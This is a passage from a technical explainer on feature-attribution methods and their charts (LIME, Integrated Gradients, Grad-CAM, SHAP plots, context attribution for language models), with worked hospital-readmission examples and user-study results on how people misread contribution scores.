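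Random sampling also makes LIME's explanations vary. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies each time and asking for the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. For images, the weighting of the copies can make LIME less stable, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected it to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". *GLIME* (2023) traces the instability to the small default width, which gives most copies so little weight that the fit converges slowly as copies are added.

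Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a statistical test. Before adding each feature to the list, they check whether its lead over the next candidate could be due to chance, and they draw more copies if it could. However, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to values that still depend on the width, and it advises users not to read much into the coefficients' exact size.

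LIME can also fail when the parts it uses to explain a prediction don't capture what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out superpixels cannot reveal this, because they all have that tone. LIME's speed also depends on the model. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

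### Integrated Gradients

Analysts with access to a neural network's internals can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the case being explained can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model whose output equals its input *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. Going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so a score based on that slope attributes none of the increase to *x*.

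Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the case *x* and multiplies it by the distance each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, the slope is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. The contributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the baseline, as Shapley values do.

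Suppose the number of patients a ward can admit is the smaller of its number of beds, *x*₁, and its number of nurses, *x*₂. The ward has one bed and three nurses, so it can admit one patient. The baseline is a ward with no beds and no nurses.

1. On the straight line from the baseline, *x*₁ = α and *x*₂ = 3α.
2. Beds are always the smaller number, so the output is α. The gradient is 1 for beds and 0 for nurses all the way along.
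3. Beds contribute (1 − 0) × 1 = 1, and nurses contribute (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither beds nor nurses add anything without the other. The two methods give different answers because the Shapley calculation changes one feature completely before changing the next, while Integrated Gradients changes them all together. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers but not the ward example, acknowledge that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

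The baseline has just as much influence. If the baseline is a ward with one bed and no nurses, the number of beds does not change, so beds contribute 0. Nurses go from 0 to 3, but the output stops rising at one nurse, a third of the way along. Their average gradient is therefore ⅓ and their contribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which means all the credit has moved from beds to nurses.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets a contribution of zero even if the network relies on it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes more generally that the distance term gives more weight to values far from the baseline. *IG2* (2024) finds no consensus on which baseline is best.

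In practice, the software adds up gradients at a series of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. By comparison, adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time, in a single Shapley order, would take 10,000 runs of the model.

The output is a positive or negative contribution for each pixel, which analysts usually display as a heat map. In one example, from a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the largest contributions on a retinal photograph fell on a few spots that looked like lesions. The edges of these spots had positive contributions and the interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion. An eye specialist could use the map to find the spots, but might well misread their negative centres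 as healthy tissue.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a simpler map from a convolutional network, a type of neural network that passes an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where the network has detected a certain pattern, such as part of an object. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate how much each feature map matters for a class such as "cat":

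$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*A*ᵏ is the *k*th feature map, *i* and *j* identify a cell in it, *Z* is the number of cells, and *y*ᶜ is the network's score for class *c*. The weight α is therefore the average gradient over the whole grid. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by the function ReLU:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

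Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and is highlighted. A cell with values 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which is set to 0, so the cell stays blank. A blank area can therefore mean either that the network detected nothing there or that it detected evidence against the class.

The map is coarse because it has no more cells than the last layer's grids. In VGG, one of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, these grids are 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The software then stretches and smooths the map to fit the photograph, which makes its edges look more precise than they are. Earlier layers have finer grids, but maps made from them separate classes less well.

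Grad-CAM can show that the network responded to the cat and not the dog beside it, but not which details led to the label "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues add those details by multiplying its heat map by a fine-grained gradient image, which brings out the stripes and pointed ears. On their own, these gradient images look almost the same for "cat" and "dog".

To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with the object's true position. The error rate was 56.5%, against 61.1% for plain gradients. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. However, this tests how well the maps locate objects, and a network may legitimately use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a butterfly in which a leaf also contributed to the answer.

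### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. The analyst covers one patch of the image with a plain square, reruns the model and records how far the score falls, then repeats this for other patches. On the readmission model, removing A alone lowers the woman's risk by 24 points, removing B alone lowers it by 20, and removing C alone lowers it by 2. LIME gives the same numbers with the narrowest kernel.

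These numbers are easy to explain to a nurse because each one comes from actually running the model. But as Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out, removing one feature at a time hides the importance of any two that can substitute for each other. The patch covering part of the image can also affect the result. *SAM* (2020) describes square artefacts that the patch leaves in the map, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that a score may drop because the network was never trained on images with a piece missing. Occlusion is also slow, because the model has to run again for every position of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation.

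### When the model is a language model

A language model's features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a text that it produces one token at a time. There is no single score to explain, so analysts usually keep the answer the model gave and measure how probable that answer becomes when part of the prompt is missing. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and quickly becomes tiny, so they work with its logarithm:

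$$\log p(R\mid C)=\sum_{t}\log p\,(r_t\mid C,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

*R* is the answer, made up of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and *C* is the prompt. Suppose a model reads a discharge letter and answers "warfarin, 3 mg" with a probability of 0.6. If deleting one sentence from the letter reduces this to 0.006, the sentence's contribution is ln(0.6/0.006), or about 4.6. This measures only the probability of that exact wording, which would also fall if the deletion led the model to give the same dose in different words.

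Single tokens are usually too small a unit for attribution. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses sentences as a compromise, because tokens produce too many combinations and paragraphs can hide the relevant detail.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea behind LIME to such answers. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures the log-odds of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model in which most coefficients are zero. It gives every sampled set the same weight, so there is no kernel width to choose. Usually only a few sentences matter to a given statement, so ContextCite doesn't need many runs. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed the alternatives, including deleting sentences one at a time, in tests on two models and three datasets. When the researchers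 planted a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

But ContextCite needs at least 32 more model runs for every new answer. A language model already computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token feeds into the next one, so using them would take almost no extra computation. Simply averaging them worked nearly as well as ContextCite on one of the two models and poorly on the other. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore used deletions on a set of training examples to learn which of the model's many attention units to rely on. The resulting method, AT2, needs no deletions for a new answer. It was about as accurate as methods that use many deletions and took several times less computation. It can also trace an answer to the intermediate reasoning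 that the model wrote first.

Other methods are still slow on long texts. *AttnTrace* (2025) takes about 10 to 20 seconds to trace an answer through a long prompt, which may suit an investigator but not a live system. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses gradients and their rates of change, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. In a test on 1,000 examples with a 14-billion-parameter model, it took 520 seconds and 47 GB of memory. A version that processes the text in overlapping windows took 325 seconds and 33 GB, but scored 0.55 on a deletion test, compared with 0.60 for the full version. For models that read both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) saves time by building one table of influences and reusing it for every token in the answer.

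Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of runs in theory. Removing each of *n* passages in turn takes *n* runs, but their method estimates all *n* effects in a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt's length. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. They also prove that no method of the same kind can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly as passages gradually fade out, and each run must compute derivatives as well as the output. Their experiment used a small model and 12 passages, and they concede that removing each passage in turn may be faster in that case.

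### Long conversations and things the model has already learned

A model's answer may rest on text it wrote earlier. In an airline conversation from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), a model tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The customer's illness and the insurance record appear much earlier, and the model has since combined them in one of its own messages. A single pass of attribution points mainly to a cancellation notice that does not mention insurance. Tokengeist instead repeats the attribution, tracing each of the model's messages back to its sources until it reaches information that the customer or the system supplied.

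Across four models, a single pass found 11–38% of the original sources, and repeated tracing found 82–94%. Other language models produced the correct answers, and people checked a sample. GPT-4.1 generated many of the conversations, but its internals are closed, so a different model processed the transcripts to supply the attention weights. In those cases, the result shows where the information appears in the conversation, which is weaker evidence about what GPT-4.1 used.

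Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction for citations in general, between sources that cause a statement and sources that support it. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) finds that most current methods identify only supporting sources. *LMLineage* (2026), for example, matches each sentence of an answer to similar passages while the model keeps working. If a model misreads the discharge letter and gives the wrong dose, no sentence in the letter supports the answer, but deleting sentences can still identify the one it misread.

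Deletion has the opposite weakness, because removing a passage may change nothing if the model learned the same fact in training. The passage then scores close to zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared the rankings of four methods, including ContextCite, before and after further training on relevant material. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

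Trinh and colleagues consider this a fault, because a user could discard a passage that is needed to check the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had presented the same behaviour as an advantage, since a lack of influential passages shows that the answer came from training. Both views are reasonable, because the first concerns whether a passage supports the answer and the second whether it caused the answer. In practice, a nurse who sees a score near zero cannot tell whether the passage is irrelevant or the model didn't need it.

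The methods also differ in the access they require, which may decide the matter for a hospital that has bought its model from a vendor:

| Method | What it needs | What its numbers mean |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries only | A part's weight in a linear model fitted near the case; the total need not match the output |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | A feature's share of the difference between the output and the baseline's output |
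| Grad-CAM | Gradients and the last layer's feature maps | Relative support for a class in each region, with evidence against it removed |
| Occlusion | Queries only | The change in output when one part is hidden |
| ContextCite | Queries that return the answer's probability | The estimated change in the answer's log-odds when a sentence is removed |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and deletions on training examples | The predicted effect of removing a passage on the answer's probability |

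## Turning contribution scores into charts

Methods such as SHAP and LIME return a list of numbers, but most users see them only as a chart. A chart can show information that the list leaves out, such as the baseline, but readers have to learn its conventions.

### One patient in three charts

The 71-year-old man in the readmission example has a predicted risk of 38%, compared with a baseline of 15%. The table lists his four contributions in percentage points and where each would begin and end on the horizontal axis of three common charts.

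| Feature | Contribution | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier admissions | +12 | 0 to 12 | 26 to 38 | 26 to 38 |
| Poor kidney result | +8 | 0 to 8 | 18 to 26 | 18 to 26 |
| Age | +6 | 0 to 6 | 12 to 18 | 12 to 18 |
| Lives with his daughter | −3 | 0 to −3 | 15 to 12 | 41 to 38 |

In a bar chart, each feature's bar starts at zero. The bar's length shows the size of the contribution and its direction shows the sign, so features with bars to the right raise the risk and those with bars to the left lower it. Colour usually shows the sign too. The nurse can quickly see that earlier admissions matter most. But neither 15% nor 38% appears on the axis, so she must already know that zero stands for the hospital's average risk.

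A waterfall plot shows how the contributions add up from the baseline to the model's output, which is on the horizontal axis. SHAP's version starts from the baseline at the bottom and works upwards from the smallest contribution to the largest, with each bar beginning where the one below it ended. Red bars move the total to the right and blue bars move it to the left, so the man's total goes from 15 to 12, then to 18, 26 and 38. If there are many features, the software combines the smallest contributions into a single bar, where positive and negative ones can cancel out.

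The running totals in a waterfall plot are easy to mistake for predictions. In the plot for the woman in the Shapley example, the total starts at the reference patient's risk of 10% and rises to 12% for living alone, 25% for poor kidney function, and 42%, her own predicted risk, for an earlier admission. The model predicts an 18% risk for a patient who lives alone and has poor kidney function but no earlier admission, but a nurse might read it from the chart as 25%. The two figures differ because each bar is an average over all the orders in which the features can be added, so the running totals don't correspond to any single order.

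A force plot puts all the contributions into one bar. Red sections, to the left of the prediction, raise the output, and blue sections, to the right, lower it. The largest contributions are closest to the prediction. For the man, the red sections run from 12 to 38 and the blue section from 38 to 41. The blue section lowers his risk but covers higher values on the axis, so the reader has to imagine the two colours pushing against each other. The baseline of 15 falls in the middle of the section for age, not at the edge of a section.

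Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether the two more elaborate charts help. They showed 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree a model's predicted prices for two houses in Boston, using a different chart for each house. Participants answered nine questions per house. The results come from a statistical model whose coefficients, converted to probabilities, give a typical participant these chances of answering correctly:

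| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most? | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Does this feature raise or lower the price? | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What is the combined effect of these features? | 49% | 56% | 40% |

For the first house, the waterfall plot had no significant advantage over the bar chart, even on combined effects, which it is designed to show. It did slightly better for the second house. The force plot did worst, mainly among people who saw it first, so practicing with another chart first may help readers understand it.

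Some of SHAP's design choices seem likely to confuse people, so Collaris and colleagues ran a second experiment with 279 new participants. They made the waterfall plot read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right. Neither change made a notable difference. Participants' visual skills hardly mattered either, and those who reported knowing more about AI did slightly worse. The researchers tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler and works about as well. But the choice of chart seems less important than the low scores on the harder questions, which people got wrong about half the time with each of the three charts.

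### Log-odds and percentage points

The man's contributions are in percentage points, but for many tree models SHAP uses log-odds by default. A chart in log-odds looks the same as one in percentage points apart from the numbers on its axis. If a patient's risk is *p* before a contribution of φ log-odds, the risk afterwards is

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\varphi}}$$

A contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds, because *e* to the power 0.7 is about 2. What this does to the risk depends on the starting point:

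| Risk before | Risk after +0.7 log-odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

A nurse who reads a bar labelled +0.7 as 0.7 percentage points will greatly underestimate the feature's effect on risk, and one who reads it as 70 points will greatly overestimate it. Two patients can have equally long bars for the same feature even if it raises one patient's risk by twice as many points as the other's.

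An analyst cannot convert log-odds bars to percentage points one at a time. Suppose two features each contribute +0.7 and the baseline risk is 10%. The first raises the risk from 10% to 18%, and the second raises it from 18% to 31%. Whichever feature she converts first gets 8 points and the other gets 13, although their bars are equal. To get contributions in percentage points, she has to calculate them directly from the model's probabilities.

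The axis can also mislead. In log-odds, the man's baseline is −1.73 and his output is −0.49, so his whole waterfall plot lies below zero even though his risk is more than double the average. ELI5, a software package that lists contributions in a coloured table, also uses contributions that add up to a score other than the predicted probability, as Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* LIME's standard display at least shows the probability in a separate bar beside the weights.

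### Choosing which outcome to explain

A patient with a 38% risk of readmission also has a 62% chance of staying out of hospital. If the chart shows contributions to the second number instead of the first, every sign changes. Earlier admissions go from +12 points to −12, and living with his daughter goes from −3 to +3. Both charts are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misread the direction of every feature's effect.

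Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, compared explanations whose contributions counted towards different outcomes, using loan applications and music recommendations. Participants found explanations easier to understand when the contributions counted towards the outcome they saw as positive, such as getting the loan, even when the model had predicted the negative outcome. The researchers also tested labels that put the direction into words, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility". With these labels, it no longer mattered which outcome the contributions counted towards, although positive labels worked better than negative ones.

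Participants in that study judged how understandable the explanations were, which doesn't show that they read them correctly. Kaufman and colleagues measured both perceived and actual understanding of a model and found a correlation of only 0.33 between them. Charting the positive outcome may also be wrong for the task. The nurse is looking for patients to phone, and a chart about the chance of staying at home would turn her reasons for calling into negative numbers. For her, a label such as "raises the risk of readmission by 12 points" is probably safer.

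Colour can also make the direction of a contribution unclear. Some of Kaufman and colleagues' participants found SHAP's colours counter-intuitive, perhaps because red marked reasons to approve a loan. Red would look more natural on a chart of readmission risk, where it would mark a higher risk.

### Curves for a single feature

Contributions explain the prediction for a patient as she is, but a user may also want to know how it would change if one feature were different. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, also called a ceteris-paribus ("other things being equal") profile, shows this for one patient. The analyst varies one feature in the patient's record, keeps the others fixed, and plots the predicted risk against the feature's value. A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves for many patients.

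In the Shapley example, an earlier admission raises the risk from 10% to 20% for a patient with healthy kidneys and from 16% to 40% for one with poor kidneys. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients have poor kidneys and none live alone. The partial dependence curve then rises by 12.8 points, from 11.2% to 24%, although the risk rises by 10 points for patients with healthy kidneys and 24 points for those with poor kidneys. If a feature raised the risk for half the patients and lowered it equally for the rest, the curve would be flat, and a reader could conclude that the model did not use the feature. Drawing the separate ICE curves on the same axes shows how the effect differs between patients.

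The reader has to remember that the height of these curves is the model's output, not a contribution, and that the analyst changed only one feature. A curve for age may therefore include the prediction for a 30-year-old who has had diabetes for 40 years.

### Printed values and simpler charts

Kaufman and colleagues compared the curves with other displays in a study of 438 people, most of them without expertise in machine learning. Everyone saw the same seven loan decisions, explained with one of six displays. They had to identify the model's decision, the most influential feature, and the features that pushed the decision towards yes or no. The comprehension score was the number of correct answers.

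| Display | Mean comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus curves | 23.9 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 |

The four displays that show each feature's effect directly did much better than the two that require readers to infer it. The researchers acknowledge that the test put the curves at somewhat of a disadvantage, because showing which feature matters most is not their main purpose.

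To test whether explicit values were the cause, Kaufman and colleagues showed a new group the same curves, adding only the model's output and the feature's contribution, which appeared when the user moved the mouse over a curve. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Participants were also somewhat more likely to see the model as biased (0.22) and trusted it somewhat less (−0.26).

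The loss of trust was reasonable because the model was biased. In a test, it approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. When the researchers used a different, highly readable chart to explain a fairer model, people trusted that model 0.44 standard deviations more than the biased one.

The last experiment compared a simple and a busier version of that chart, both explaining the biased model. The simple one had no axes, while the busier one kept them and added ceteris-paribus curves when the user pointed at a feature. Comprehension differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, but people who saw the busier chart perceived less bias (by 0.27) and trusted the model more (by 0.20). These effects are small, but they mean a vendor could make a biased model look more trustworthy by adding correct information to its chart.

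Many participants also said that colour, bars and printed values helped them, but very few mentioned the baseline, the starting value to which SHAP adds each contribution.

### Many patients in one chart

A beeswarm plot shows the contributions for a whole set of patients, with one row per feature and one dot per patient in every row. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's contribution for that patient, and dots pile up where many patients have similar contributions. Colour shows the value of the feature, usually with blue for low and red for high. This can mislead readers used to waterfall plots, where red means that a feature raised the output. If high kidney function lowers the risk of readmission, patients who have it appear as red dots on the left.

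The reader also cannot follow one patient from row to row. A dependence plot shows a single row in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical one.

Analysts with hundreds of features often draw one bar per feature, showing the average size of its contributions, and rank the features by bar length. This ranking can hide a feature that matters in only a few cases, or place it too high. Suppose an unusual blood result contributes 60 points for 5 patients in 100 and nothing for the others, while age contributes 2 points, up or down, for everyone. The blood result averages 3 points and age averages 2, so the blood result ranks first even though it is irrelevant to 95 of the 100 patients. The bar for age also does not show that age raised some patients' risk and lowered others'.

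In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in real data. Their model predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average contribution, at 0.73, but were among the three largest contributions for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by the gap between their highest and lowest contributions, because a few people had extremely large losses.

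That range can depend on a single person, so Okeson and colleagues also used the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a model of the risk of death, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count still ranked highly by the percentile gap. It mattered for a sizeable group of people, while the red cell count may have mattered only for a few outliers.

Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers about their work, and all ten used the standard feature ranking. Seven of them then examined a model, first with that ranking alone and then with three others added. At first, most described the model in terms of its top few features. The extra rankings made them less sure of their answers and led some of them to find faults in the data. One found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible reading that suggests missing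 or mistyped values.

The beeswarm plots had shown much of this information from the beginning, but the developers had still been overconfident. Several developers worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in ordinary work. The study was small and everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the added doubt could have come just from looking at the model a second time.

### Heat maps

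In a heat map, position shows where in the input a score belongs, and colour, rather than length, shows how large it is. The software often gives the highest score in each image the strongest colour. The same red on two scans may therefore represent very different contributions, and a scan on which nothing mattered much can still have a bright red spot. The reader has to know the scale and whether the map shows evidence against the answer, which Grad-CAM's maps leave out.

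A heat map over text shades each word according to its score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the shades as intended. They showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model. They assigned the shades at random, so any pattern in the ratings that wasn't a response to the shade had to come from the words or the readers.

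The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but several irrelevant things also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ones, which suggests that people mixed the model's judgement with their own. One participant gave a full stop shaded red only a 3, saying it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

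A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word and sentence length. In a third study, 60 people saw actual scores from Integrated Gradients, and word length again affected their ratings. This effect could matter in a discharge letter, where a short word such as "not" may determine what a sentence means.

The third study also tested two remedies. Replacing the shading with bars of equal width in a separate area from the text eliminated the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to compensate for the expected errors introduced a different distortion by word length, though it did stop ratings from drifting as people worked through the sentences. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. With bars, people still judged a word partly by how it ranked within its sentence.

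Heat maps are also less familiar than their designers may assume. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the internals of language models for 13 philosophy graduate students. Ten said they were only slightly familiar with heat maps or not familiar at all. Several asked to see the actual words instead.

PatchLens, which Lincroft and colleagues later built, shows a grid with one row for each token in the prompt and one column for each layer of the model. Each cell contains the token that the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a user can watch the prediction change across layers until it settles on "Rome". The user can then drag a cell from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto this grid and see whether the answer changes to "Paris". If it does, the information in that cell was enough to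 change the prediction, which is stronger evidence than a shaded word provides.

The researchers compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a language model's parts, in a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users. In written comments, 35% of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. For jargon or missing background knowledge, the figures were 10% and 45%.

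Readable words seem to have made the material less intimidating, but users struggled with the grid and the dragging instead. These percentages are rough because the two researchers who classified the comments often had to resolve disagreements. PatchLens users did not clearly learn more. They averaged 7.4 correct answers on a 13-question test, compared with 8.7 for the other group, and the study was too small to show whether that gap was real.

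## What a contribution score does not tell you about the model

Users can read a contribution chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because they often want to know something a contribution does not measure, such as whether a feature affects a disease or what would happen if the feature's value changed.

### Two copies of one test result

Hospital records often contain the same information twice. Suppose a kidney result reaches the model as *x*₁, from the laboratory, and again as *x*₂, an exact copy in the discharge summary. The model is *f* = 10*x*₁, so it uses only the laboratory field. On the scale the hospital uses, both fields are 1 for this patient and average 0 across all patients. Her output is therefore 10 points above the baseline, and the two versions of Shapley values divide these points differently:

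| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output when neither field is known | 0 | 0 |
| Output when only *x*₁ is known | 10 | 10 |
| Output when only *x*₂ is known | 0 | 10 |
| Output when both are known | 10 | 10 |
| **Contribution of *x*₁** | 10 | 5 |
| **Contribution of *x*₂** | 0 | 5 |

The versions differ only when *x*₂ is known and *x*₁ is not. The interventional version fills in *x*₁ from all patients, whose average *x*₁ is 0. The conditional version fills it in only from patients with the same *x*₂, all of whom have an *x*₁ of 1. In the conditional version, whichever field is added first therefore gets all 10 points, so each field averages 5.

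The interventional answer is true of the formula, since changing *x*₂ alone would not change the output. But someone who knew only *x*₂ could predict the output perfectly, so the conditional answer is true of the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that the conditional answer is misleading. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that each version suits a different purpose.

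One example for the interventional version is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Researchers trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional contribution is exactly how much the prediction changes when you reset that feature to its average.

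The conditional version was better at finding relevant genes. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional contributions gave the omitted genes some credit and so recovered more of the 40. But the researchers got much the same result by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

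Conditional contributions can go to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people to train a model that predicts the risk of death. They left out body mass index, but it still received a contribution because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist size. This would confuse a developer looking for a fault in the formula, but it could help an auditor. A lender might leave ethnicity out of its model but use postcodes that reveal it, as in redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Conditional contributions could expose this, whereas interventional ones would give ethnicity zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this use of the conditional version but finds serious problems with both versions.

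Interventional contributions also depend on which model the training happened to produce. The formula 5*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ gives every real patient the same output as 10*x*₁, because the two fields are always equal, so no accuracy test on real records could tell the two models apart. But its interventional contributions are 5 and 5 instead of 10 and 0.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues describe models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that patients with asthma were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate below that of the others. The models' inputs described patients on arrival, not their later care, so the benefit of the treatment appeared as a benefit of asthma.

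Suppose, with invented figures, that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 5% of those with asthma. An accurate model reproduces these figures, so asthma contributes −6 percentage points to the predicted risk. That contribution correctly describes the model, and 5% is a good prediction as long as the hospital keeps treating patients with asthma intensively. But perhaps 20% of them would die with ordinary care. A doctor who used the score to decide who could safely go home would send home some of the patients in the greatest danger.

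Switching to the interventional version of the score would not show how asthma affects pneumonia patients, because it changes a field in the record and reruns the model without changing the patient or the treatment. To find out, researchers need a medical study, or at least a causal model that includes the treatment.

Sarpong and Commey list claims from published research that feature contributions cannot support. One is that a feature with a larger contribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon. The asthma mistake is an example of this. Managers and doctors are likely to make such claims because they have to make decisions. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that engineers hand over a ranking of features and think they have explained the model, while decision-makers want to know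 how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention.

Sarpong and Commey also list the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's contribution. This claim might seem safer because it is only about the model, not the world.

### An impossibility theorem

Suppose a model predicts risk from systolic blood pressure alone. The reference patient has a pressure of 120 and a risk of 10%, and the patient being explained has a pressure of 180 and a risk of 20%. With only one feature, any method whose contributions add up to the difference must give blood pressure +10 points. But the model could take many shapes between and beyond these two values:

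| Model | Risk at 120 | Risk at 160 | Risk at 170 | Risk at 180 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 10% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20% | +10 |
| Peaks at 160, then falls | 10% | 25% | 22.5% | 20% | +10 |

Lowering the patient's pressure to 170 reduces the predicted risk in the first model and raises it in the second. The contribution is the same in both, so it cannot show which way the prediction would move.

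*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the output minus the baseline, a property also called efficiency. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same contribution as it would from its own function alone.

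The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for linear models contributions can answer the question correctly.

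A user who relies on contributions to tell whether the output rises or falls with a feature may do no better than by guessing. Someone who ignores the contributions and answers "rises" at random 70% of the time will be right for 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones, which adds up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the contributions can guarantee a higher total.

They apply this result to three tasks:

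- Local sensitivity: does the output respond to a very small change in a feature?
- Recourse: should a person raise or lower a feature to get a better output?
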